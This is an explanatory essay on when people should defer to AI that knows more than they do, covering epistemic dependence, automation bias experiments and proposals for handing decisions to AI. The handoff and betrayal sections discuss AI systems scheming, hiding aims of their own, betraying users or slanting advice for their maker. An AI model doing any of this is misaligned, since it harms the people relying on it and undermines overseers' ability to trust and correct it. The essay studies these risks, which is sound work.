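# Human roles when AI knows far more than people: trust, over-reliance and people as inputs to machine-led organisations

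## What it means for a machine to know more than the people who rely on it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system knows more than the people who rely on it when it can work out things in some field that they cannot. This difference is called the knowledge gap. "Know" is used loosely here, since philosophers have not settled whether such systems understand anything, but a person who needs an answer faces the same choice either way. The gap is old in narrow tasks such as arithmetic, where pocket calculators opened one, and chess, where programs have beaten the best players since the late 1990s. General-purpose AI has made it much broader. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading ones every week.

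People who know less than a machine can be in two different positions. Some receive its output, such as a diagnosis or a loan refusal, and have to judge it or accept it. Others may supply what machine-run work needs from outside, such as physical labour or a signature on a lease.

The size of the gap between AI and people in late 2026 depends on the kind of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and found the horizon still doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of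 Human Work* (2026). Faisal notes that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. People still did better on tasks that call for judgement. METR staff had models design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Models are furthest ahead where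 software can mark the answer, partly because developers train them by reinforcement learning, which needs a clear signal of success.

### Better, opaque, uncheckable

When people describe a machine as beyond them, they may have any of three conditions in mind, and each can occur without the others.

A machine can know more than its user without being hard to understand or check. A sudoku app quickly solves a grid that its owner couldn't, but a programmer can read its method line by line, and the owner can check the solution by looking over the grid.

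The photo library on the same phone is an example of opacity, which means that people cannot follow a system's internal workings even when they can inspect them. The program uses millions of learned numbers to sort pictures by face. An engineer can print out every number and still be unable to say why a blurred face went into the aunt's album rather than the cousin's. There is no knowledge gap, however, because the owner recognises the aunt at a glance and can see whether the picture is in the right album.

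People cannot check a satnav's answer when it directs a driver off the motorway to save ten minutes. The driver may have driven a taxi for thirty years and know the roads as well as any map, and the route-finding method may be in standard computing textbooks. But nobody can drive both routes at the same time, so nobody finds out which was quicker.

These differences matter because a remedy for one condition often does nothing for another. A full explanation of how the satnav works would not tell the driver whether the motorway had been faster. A wide knowledge gap may do little harm if people can easily check the machine's answers. AI systems have been able to settle old mathematical conjectures because software can verify a proof step by step. The ability to check also varies. A patient who gets a prognosis from a machine will learn whether it was right, though perhaps too late to act on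 it. If a bank refuses an applicant a loan on a machine's advice, she will never learn whether she would have repaid it.

It also matters whose knowledge the machine's is compared with. If a model knows more than a patient but not more than the patient's cardiologist, the patient can still ask the cardiologist. If it knows more than the cardiologist too, a second opinion from a human may be worse than the model's. The hardest cases are those in which the model is also opaque and no one can check its answer in time.

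### Trust and reliance

People in such cases still have to act, and when they act on a machine's output they are relying on it, whatever they feel about the machine. Trust is reliance plus the expectation that the trusted party will not let them down.

*Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, gave the distinction between trust and reliance its standard form. Baier starts from the fact that nobody can guard everything they care about. The owner of a stamp collection, for example, must sometimes leave it with someone else, who then has the power to do harm. For Baier, this is trust if the owner counts on the other person's goodwill and not merely on their regular habits. A friend who sold the stamps would betray that trust. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied only on his habits when they set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been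 disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them.

Baier's later lecture *Trust* divides the belief involved in trust into belief in the other's goodwill and belief in the other's competence. People can test a machine's competence, at least where they can check some of its answers, but whether it has goodwill is a separate question. A thermometer has none, and a person who talks of trusting it means only that it has been accurate. One can hold the same view of an AI system and say that any trust properly belongs to the company that built it, which chose what to train it for and can betray its customers in the full sense. That seems right for most present uses. It seems less apt for a system that pursues goals of its own accord over days, because such a system, unlike a thermometer, can work against the person who relies on it. That person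 has the same reason to worry whether or not one calls this ill will. The choice between "trust" and "reliance" also matters in practice, because people usually stop watching those they trust but remain free to check what they merely rely on.

### Hardwig's argument

People acted on knowledge they could not verify long before machines supplied it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of his beliefs but not for all of them, and he doubted that he had the mathematical ability to follow the evidence for some, such as relativity physics.

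Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something on another person's word. Suppose person A has good reasons to believe a proposition, and person B lacks those reasons but has good reasons to believe that A has them. Then B's belief is rational too, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never become competent to do it, and would not understand A's evidence on seeing it. Hardwig pointed out that this kind of reason is odd, because learning that A has studied the matter gives B evidence about A but adds no support for the proposition itself. All of that support lies in A's evidence. However long the chain of people who take each other's word, it has to end with someone who has the evidence itself.

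Hardwig argued that a layperson who reads up on a subject and then overrules a specialist ends up with worse beliefs, because they have replaced a long inquiry with a short one. Asking other specialists about the first is sensible, but the layperson then has to rely on them too. A good objection from a layperson may change the specialist's mind, but only someone with the specialist's training can tell whether it is good. Hardwig therefore concluded that where expertise exists, it is usually rational to defer, which means adopting the expert's answer in place of one's own judgement. He made an important exception for laypeople who suspect that the expert has a stake in the outcome or is lying. Such suspicions matter more for laypeople than for the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument itself and will detect a peer's bias that way.

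Scientists are in the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five regional groups then examined more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that showed the short-lived particles they were looking for. One author told Hardwig that many of the others would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggested that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

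The argument shows that it can be rational to believe something without verifying it. It does not explain how to pick the right expert, and Hardwig conceded that a patient with conflicting medical opinions faces an "often excruciating" problem. Whether B's belief is rational depends on B's reasons for thinking that A is competent and honest, and those reasons change when A is a machine.

### When the expert is a machine

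Hardwig's experts earn their standing through sustained, systematic inquiry, and a layperson can find out whether a cardiologist has done this. The user of an AI system has to rely mostly on its record and the word of the company that sells it. A good record can be a good reason to trust the system, but several things that make it tolerable to depend on human experts are missing or weaker with AI.

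Human experts make different mistakes from one another. If two doctors each misread a certain sign once in a hundred cases, and do so independently, both will be wrong about the same patient once in ten thousand. Two copies of one model share their training, so the second may well repeat the first one's error and only make people more confident in it. If the model has 700 million weekly users, a fault that affects one user in ten thousand also reaches 70,000 people in a week. A developer who finds the fault can correct it for everybody at once, which a medical school cannot do with its graduates. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and comparing copies won't reveal a mistake that they all make.

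A patient who relies on a model also has no professional to hold to account. A doctor is identifiable and can lose a licence or the respect of colleagues. This gives the doctor a reason to take care, and gives the patient grounds for confidence that don't require medical knowledge. A company may answer for its product, but no one in the company considered this patient's case. If a model outperforms every specialist, it also lacks the human peers Hardwig relied on to expose bias. Another model could take their place, but it may have learned from much the same data.

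An AI system's fluency is a poor guide to the quality of its answers. A cardiologist asked about a leaking roof will probably hesitate, and listeners take the hesitation as a sign that she has reached the limit of her expertise. AI systems write as fluently about roofs as about hearts, but their actual ability is uneven. Bengio and colleagues call it "jagged" because the systems manage difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones.

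Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, compare AI with the tools examiners have allowed before. A candidate with a book still has to apply the facts in it, and one with a calculator still has to decide what to compute. An AI assistant can often do the whole task, so the candidate may score well by passing on its reply. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of that strategy the AI floor, *c*. If a candidate succeeds on a question with probability *P*, the question provides only a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of the information about the candidate that it would provide without the floor. Where copying works 60 per cent of the time and the candidate succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a quarter of the information is left. Peh and colleagues add that people who know that models invent facts may still fail to catch an invented fact in their own work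 under time pressure.

Similarly, outside examinations, a well-argued memo is weaker evidence than it used to be that its author knows the subject. This matters for Hardwig's layperson, who doesn't have to understand the subject but must be able to find people who do.

### People as parts

A person who receives a machine's output may act as its judge, with the ability and authority to reject it, or simply as its recipient. As the gap in knowledge grows, a judge who can no longer tell good answers from bad ones becomes a recipient in practice, even if they keep the authority to reject them. In both roles, the machine's work is at least nominally for people. A person may instead work for the machine or be one of the resources it uses.

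In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), considered both people who take a machine's answers and people who become its components. He thought it degrading to chain a man to an oar as a source of power, and almost as degrading to give him a repetitive factory job that needs a tiny fraction of his brain. Near the end of the book, he extended the idea of a machine to bureaus, armies and corporations. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" and not as responsible human beings, he argued, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because they are still parts of a machine. In the same passage, he warned against handing decisions to machines, whether of metal or of people, without asking them the right questions.

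People still ran the corporations Wiener described, but with AI agents they no longer have to. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, payments and the web. It can use these tools to advertise a job and pay whoever does it, and companies have already tried putting AI agents in charge of human staff. In a machine-led organisation, AI systems set tasks, allocate resources and judge results, with or without human workers. A person in it is a human input when considered as something the organisation uses. The organisation may use people for their labour, as in Wiener's factory, or for their data, judgement, physical presence or legal standing, such as the capacity to sign a contract.

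Which of these remain in demand depends on how capable AI becomes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and METR's judgement tasks suggest that the public models of late 2026 do not yet meet that standard. If AGI arrived, few people could judge its output unaided, and an organisation it ran would have little reason to pay people for the quality of their thinking. The organisation might still need people for physical tasks, such as opening a door, or for signatures that a court would recognise.

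## When it is rational to defer to a better-informed machine

Hardwig concluded that a layperson should usually adopt an expert's answer, but this leaves open what she should do with the reasons she already had. Suppose a junior doctor sees a fracture on an X-ray, and a program that reads X-rays more accurately than she does reports none. She might set her own reading aside altogether, or keep it as evidence but give the program's report more weight. Philosophers debated this choice for human authorities before anyone applied the debate to AI.

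### The pre-emption view

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that when a person accepts an authority, its verdict replaces her own reasons. Linda Zagzebski extended this idea, known as the pre-emption view, from action to belief. The person may still be aware of the replaced reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, recounts Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light who knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive. She stops because the law requires it, without weighing that requirement against anything else. According to the review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she allows that an object or even a strategy can be an authority, so a program presumably could be one too.

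Raz supported the view with what Lackey calls the track-record argument. In it, a person knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does, but she still makes up her own mind and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. She does as well as the authority when the extra weight tips her towards its view, but otherwise keeps her own higher rate of error. Raz concluded that she can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

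The X-ray case gives an idea of how much accuracy a doctor loses by deferring to the program only some of the time. Suppose the doctor reads 70 per cent of X-rays correctly and the program 95 per cent. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to misread the X-rays the program gets wrong than the ones it gets right. Since a bone is either broken or not, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

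| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 66.5% (agree) | 3.5% (disagree) |
| Doctor wrong | 28.5% (disagree) | 1.5% (agree) |

The doctor and the program disagree on 32 per cent of X-rays, and the program is right in 0.285/0.32 of those cases, or about 89 per cent. The doctor's general record of 70 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often she is right when they disagree, which is only about 11 per cent of the time. Her accuracy would be 95 per cent if she always followed the program, but 82.5 per cent if she backed her own judgement in a random half of their disagreements.

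Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people at this kind of task. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the subject has to predict the colour. Rats choose green every time, so they are right 75 per cent of the time. People choose green on about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the sequence.

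### Lackey's objections

Lackey replies that the argument supports following the authority but not disregarding one's own reasons. A person can weigh all the evidence and still find that the authority's verdict outweighs the rest every time. This is true in the X-ray case, where weighing also has a practical advantage. When the doctor and the program agree, their shared answer is right 97.8 per cent of the time, but when they disagree, the program is right 89 per cent of the time. A doctor who disregards her own reading will be 95 per cent confident in both situations, while one who weighs it will still follow the program every time but will know to send the patients they disagree about for a second scan.

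Other objections concern authorities who say something absurd or vile. Suppose a churchgoer takes her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Pre-emption seems to make it rational for her to believe him, whatever she knows about women. Zagzebski replies that a speaker can lose his authority by making an outrageous claim. If a physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient is more confident that this is too many than that the physician is a good guide. *Preemptive Authority*, an essay on such cases, gives the example of an expert who forecasts a rain of millstones, and reports that most philosophers think this discredits the expert.

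Lackey points out that a claim looks outrageous only in comparison with one's other beliefs, so the patient who refuses the pills has weighed the physician's word against her own evidence after all. In an insular group, most of a member's other beliefs come from the same leaders, so little of what those leaders say will look outrageous to her. A person who stops trusting an authority after years of pre-emption may have almost no evidence of her own, because she had no reason to collect any. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) adds the problem of experts who prey on the people who defer to them.

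Augusto Kern Hexsel defends a narrower version of pre-emption, on which laypeople may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases. He argues that this version does not leave them at a predator's mercy. Once defenders of pre-emption allow such exceptions, they and their critics give similar practical advice. Both would have the doctor follow the program on an ordinary X-ray and ignore it if it reported a fracture in a photograph of a cat. It is harder to say which less obvious cases are exceptions.

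### Information the machine lacks

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes that a user should by default defer to a system that has proved itself superior in its field. She should hold back if the question falls outside the field in which people have validated the system, if there are signs of bias or recurring error, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if she has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

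Lange thinks that the old objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is a machine. An opaque system may give the user no reasoning to replace her own, and its good record tempts her to assume that it has already taken account of whatever she knows. Few current systems meet Lange's standard for default deference, though narrow medical imaging programs with rigorous clinical validation come close. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues more radically that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise and that accuracy alone obliges nobody to rely on them. That may be right about expertise, but the program in the X-ray case would still be right in 89 per cent of the disagreements.

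Information that only the doctor has can change those odds. Raz's argument applies only if "there is no other relevant information available". Suppose that in a tenth of cases the doctor has examined the patient and learned something decisive that the X-ray doesn't show. In those cases she is right 99 per cent of the time and the program only 60 per cent, while their overall accuracy remains 70 and 95 per cent respectively. If she overrides the program in those cases and follows it in all the others, her accuracy rises to 98.9 per cent, higher than either could reach alone. Lackey makes the general point that following an authority except when one knows it is wrong is better than always following it.

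However, the doctor must be right about which cases are exceptions. Suppose she only feels sure that a tenth of cases are exceptions, and in those cases she is right 70 per cent of the time and the program 95 per cent. Overriding it then lowers her accuracy from 95 to 92.5 per cent. If the system can hold a conversation, a safer option, which Lange also suggests, is to tell it what she knows and ask again. If the answer stays the same, she can no longer object that the system lacked her information, though it may still have misjudged it.

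Correlated errors have a different effect. If the doctor and the program tend to misread the same blurred images, they will disagree less often. If the doctor misreads every X-ray that the program misreads, they disagree on 25 per cent of X-rays, and the program is right in all of those cases. If they are never wrong together, the program is right in about 86 per cent of disagreements. Correlation alone therefore never gives the doctor a reason to prefer her own reading, but it does make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. When she shares all the program's errors, an answer they agree on is right only 93 per cent of the time, and her disagreement never reveals a program error. People who learned a subject from the same model they now consult may be close to this position.

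### An adviser with different aims

These calculations treat the machine as an instrument that is sometimes wrong. An accuracy figure measures how often the machine's answers were right in the cases tested, not what the machine or the company behind it is trying to achieve. An adviser whose goals differ from those of the person it advises may slant its answers, and the person may have no way to tell.

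The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that an adviser whose aims differ from the listener's can credibly convey less than one who shares them, even when the listener knows exactly how their aims differ. In their model, the adviser learns a fact and sends the listener a message, which takes no effort to send and which the listener cannot check. The listener then acts on it.

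Suppose a roofing company's program tells a homeowner how much to spend on repairs. The right amount could be anything from £0 to £10,000, with every figure equally likely. The homeowner wants to spend exactly the right amount, the company would like her to spend £1,000 more, and each is worse off in proportion to the square of the gap between what she spends and what they prefer. If she believed exact figures, the company would do best if the program reported £5,000 for a £4,000 job. She can foresee this and subtract £1,000, but then the company would do better if the program added £2,000, and so on, so exact figures cannot be credible.

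The program can still credibly make a cruder report, that the job is either small, meaning under £3,000, or large. The homeowner then spends the middle of the reported range, £1,500 or £6,500. For a job of exactly £3,000, the company would like her to spend £4,000, which is equally far from £1,500 and £6,500, so it gains nothing by misreporting jobs on either side of the £3,000 line. The program can credibly give more detail when the conflict of interest is smaller. If the company wanted her to spend only £100 extra, the program could credibly distinguish up to seven sizes of job. If it wanted £2,500 extra or more, none of the program's reports would be informative.

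How much the adviser knows makes no difference in this model. A program that could price the job to the penny would still convey only "small" or "large". The homeowner would learn more if she could check the figures, or if she had good grounds to think that the program reported honestly even when honesty cost the company money, but the model excludes both possibilities.

Whether to let a machine decide should depend on more than its honesty. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) compares the choice to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. The board may be wise to reject a candidate who is perfectly honest, obeys every order and would leave when dismissed, if her values or appetite for risk would take the organisation in a direction the board does not want. Kokotajlo distinguishes decision handoffs from trust handoffs, either of which can happen without the other. In a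 decision handoff, an AI system in effect makes the decisions, including when a human formally approves them but just does whatever it recommends. In a trust handoff, the system could seriously harm its users if it chose to, and they rely on it not to.

### The risk of betrayal

Deferring to a machine is worth the risk if the expected benefit is positive. Let *g* be the gain over deciding for oneself when all goes normally, *L* the loss if the machine betrays the person, and *e* the probability that it does. The expected benefit is (1 − *e*)*g* − *eL*, which is positive only if *e* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the gain is 1 and the loss is 999, the limit is 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. A person who is 99.8 per cent sure that the machine will not betray her should still decide for herself, because the remaining 0.2 per cent risk is twice the limit.

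The machine's accuracy affects this test only through *g*, which already allows for ordinary mistakes. Greater accuracy raises *g*, but raising *g* from 1 to 2 only moves the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A good record on routine cases does little to show that *e* is small, because a system that would betray its users only when the stakes were high could have the same record. Nobody can measure *e* to a tenth of a percentage point for a new AI system.

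Reducing the loss is often easier. If the machine's owner limits what it can affect, or makes its actions reversible, so that the loss from a betrayal is 9 instead of 999, the limit rises to 10 per cent. The limit also rises when the alternative to deferring is bad, because *g* measures the improvement on that alternative. Kokotajlo's example is an arms race on the brink of world war, in which leaders might reasonably hand strategy to AI systems they are unsure of. If deferring would avert a disaster as bad as the betrayal, *g* equals *L* and the limit is 50 per cent. One reader replied that trusting the systems may well make sense despite a serious chance that they are plotting against people. Kokotajlo answered that he had allowed for worse alternatives, but that people should not come to treat trusting untrustworthy machines as normal. Leaders who are eager to defer have a motive to exaggerate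 how bad the alternative is, so the estimate of *g* deserves as much scrutiny as the estimate of *e*.

### Deference on moral questions

Many people who follow a satnav would hesitate to defer to a program about what is right. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about routes. A user who wonders whether a steak is worth the animal's suffering types in the question and adopts the answer. Howell thinks something is wrong with this even if moral questions have true answers and the app reliably gives them.

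How wrong it seems to defer to the app depends on what the user takes from it. Relying on it only for facts, such as whether an animal can feel pain, seems harmless. She might also ask it to apply values she already holds, as someone might ask a priest how to balance honesty against honouring her parents. Howell finds this somewhat troubling, and more so if she doesn't know which of her values produced the answer. He is most troubled by a user who adopts a new basic value because the app endorses it.

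Doubts about reliability do not seem to explain the unease about moral deference. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that view for that reason alone, even though he has no special reason to think his former self was mistaken or lying. Disagreement among moral experts doesn't explain the unease either. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet we would worry more about someone who had to look that up than about someone who looked up a controversial question. Howell concludes that deferring may often be right but that it reveals a shortcoming in the person who needs to do it.

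In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch (2014) argues that people sometimes have a duty to defer. Other things being equal, they ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and an adviser with better moral judgement can reduce that risk. If the figures from the X-ray case applied, a person who insisted on her own judgement would act wrongly in 30 per cent of cases instead of 5, and other people would suffer for it. Enoch accepts that deferring still seems fishy, and attributes this to the emotions that go with moral judgement, which respond to particular things such as a friend's pain. Someone who visits a friend in hospital because an adviser has certified that visiting is right does the right thing, but the friend would prefer a visitor who was worried about her.

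Enoch's argument is hard to reject when someone else would be harmed by the mistake. Its weak point is that it assumes people can identify the better adviser, and no software can check moral answers the way it checks proofs. Howell suggests that people could test an adviser on the moral questions they judge well, then defer to that adviser on others. This works less well with AI systems, because their ability in one area is a poor guide to their ability in another.

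*AI as IA* (2025) considers the complaint that an AI adviser delivers the results of moral reasoning "on a plate", so its users never learn to reason. One reply is that nobody would criticise a man for leaving most of his investment decisions to a trusted adviser. This reply is less convincing for someone who carries a moral adviser everywhere on his phone and accepts its advice without hesitation. A "Socratic" adviser, which prompts users to work out better opinions for themselves, would largely avoid the problem.

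*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes assistants that make moral judgements for people, which could cause people's moral faculties to atrophy, from assistants that help people deliberate. Some assistants of the second kind are designed to start from the user's own values. This avoids Howell's most troubling case, but it also means the assistant will help a user with bad principles apply them.

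All these arguments concern the person who defers. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) considers the person whose life or liberty is at stake. It argues that a machine's decision can wrong her even if human experts agree that it is correct, because respect for her dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. On this view, a judge could presumably consult a program but could not simply impose the sentence it recommended.

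### Proposals for handing over judgement

Recent proposals differ most over whether people should hand over moral decisions. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, would keep these decisions with people. Under its proposal, if AI had become too capable to control and time was short, developers would let AI systems do almost all the work of making later systems safe, including the strategic decisions. People would keep control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, and the systems would have to remain open to human correction.

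Redwood Research recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable than top human experts. More capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming, which means hiding aims of their own. This recommendation conflicts with the track-record argument, which would favour the most accurate adviser available. It is consistent with the betrayal test, because extra ability is not worth having if it raises *e* by more than the gain can justify. Redwood thinks the chance that the systems would manage the risks is probably above 90 per cent, given a good start and a lead of about a month, but warns that deferring in a rush would be hugely dangerous.

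Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually hand over most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, to AI systems. He expects these systems to become more virtuous, cleverer and faster than people, and notes that nearly every past society made grave moral errors without noticing. He would first require strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, are good at philosophy, are willing to revise their values and have stable preferences. They should also be far more intelligent than people and have proved themselves on lower-stakes work such as running a company.

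Current systems fail at least one of these conditions, since Adelstein himself notes that their preferences are not consistent and stable over time. He suggests judging their philosophical ability by asking professional philosophers whether AI systems have overtaken the best humans, which is Hardwig's method of finding an expert through other experts. This method would become harder to apply as the gap widened, because the philosophers could no longer fully follow the arguments they were judging.

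Kokotajlo expects the people in charge of powerful AI to hand over trust too early, while the danger still outweighs the benefit, and to hand over decisions too late, keeping humans in the loop when they mostly get in the way. A commenter on his essay described a case that is hard to classify as one or the other. If a president makes every decision herself but bases them all on an AI system's briefings, that starts to look like handing over the decisions too.

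*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* raises the possibility that AI systems will later hand decisions back to people, and recommends keeping human decision-making institutions intact until then. Keeping them would also limit the loss if the handover to AI went badly, provided that the people in those institutions still knew how to govern and the machines let them.

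## How people rely on machine advice, including wrong advice

In experiments, people follow machine advice that they had the means to reject, and they also turn down advice that would have helped them. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that it causes. An error of commission is following wrong output, as when a doctor puts a sound arm in plaster because a program reported a fracture. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. A doctor might miss a cracked elbow, for example, because the program marked only a broken wrist in the same image. Experimenters mostly measure errors of commission, since they can show people a wrong answer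 and count how many adopt it.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperforms them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which some users hesitated to accept predictions from models that were substantially more accurate than people, and explanations did not resolve this hesitation.

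Measuring reliance takes two figures, because a general warning to be sceptical will tend to make people accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones. The catch rate is the share of a machine's errors that a human reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly replaces. A reviewer who rejected everything would let no machine error through but would also lose every correct answer.

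### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants attempted seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. In a typical puzzle of this type, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. The pen seems to cost 10p but costs 5p.

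Participants with access to AI had a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. They could consult or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short, confident justification.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they opened on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Those with access did about 25 percentage points better than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points worse when it was wrong. Their average confidence was 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were false. Participants who got more false answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after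 every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and stays in charge of the reasoning. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is statistically better than the person.

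The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who opened the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure got 71.3 per cent right when the chatbot was correct and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. People in a hurry who used a reliable chatbot therefore did better than people with unlimited time and no help.

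In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This raised their rejection rate for wrong advice from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent and their acceptance rate for correct advice from 87.6 to 92.2 per cent, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

| Participants | Right without chatbot | Right when chatbot was right | Right when chatbot was wrong |
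|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

However, wrong chatbot advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points among participants who got pay and feedback, compared with 12 among those who got neither. The drop was larger because pay and feedback greatly improved accuracy on the puzzle people did without the chatbot. The comparison is rough, because each person in this experiment did only one such puzzle.

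People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow it when it was wrong. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking problems through, were less affected by its errors.

### How often people accepted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave found that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time in the first experiment, and 73.2 per cent of the time across all three experiments and a small online repeat of the first. The pooled figure is lower partly because it includes the participants given pay and feedback, who accepted wrong answers only 57.9 per cent of the time.

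Both figures exclude puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, and followed that answer on 79.8 per cent of those. They therefore followed a wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all the puzzles for which the chatbot had one.

Counting how often people accept wrong answers overstates the harm, because many would have made the same mistake anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were the obvious ones, and participants working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened it, the overall drop of 14.3 points amounts to about 27 points on those puzzles (14.3/0.528). So for every 100 puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they copied its answer on about 80 but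 lost only about 27 correct answers. The assumption is plausible, since in the later experiments people who opened the chatbot once or never scored much like people without it.

### Annotators and pathologists

Unlike the puzzles, much of the advice that machines give requires special knowledge. In an experiment cited in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people a routine office task, checking greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were.

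People caught far fewer errors when they had to understand the accounting rules to spot them. They correctly handled 82 per cent of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When the error involved the accounting rules, the rate fell to 31 per cent, although the rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct suggestion. It looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21 per cent of people accepted it.

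The effort needed to correct a suggestion also mattered. Half the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right figure. Those who had to type marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics among them were more accurate than the enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helps when most suggestions are wrong, as were four of the seven that counted towards the score. If one suggestion in twenty were wrong, the same suspicion might do more harm than good, so this result doesn't show that sceptics make better reviewers in general.

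Experts can also be misled by wrong machine advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the participants saw the same images again with estimates from a working AI system, which was accurate on about half of them and substantially wrong on the rest. The study counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

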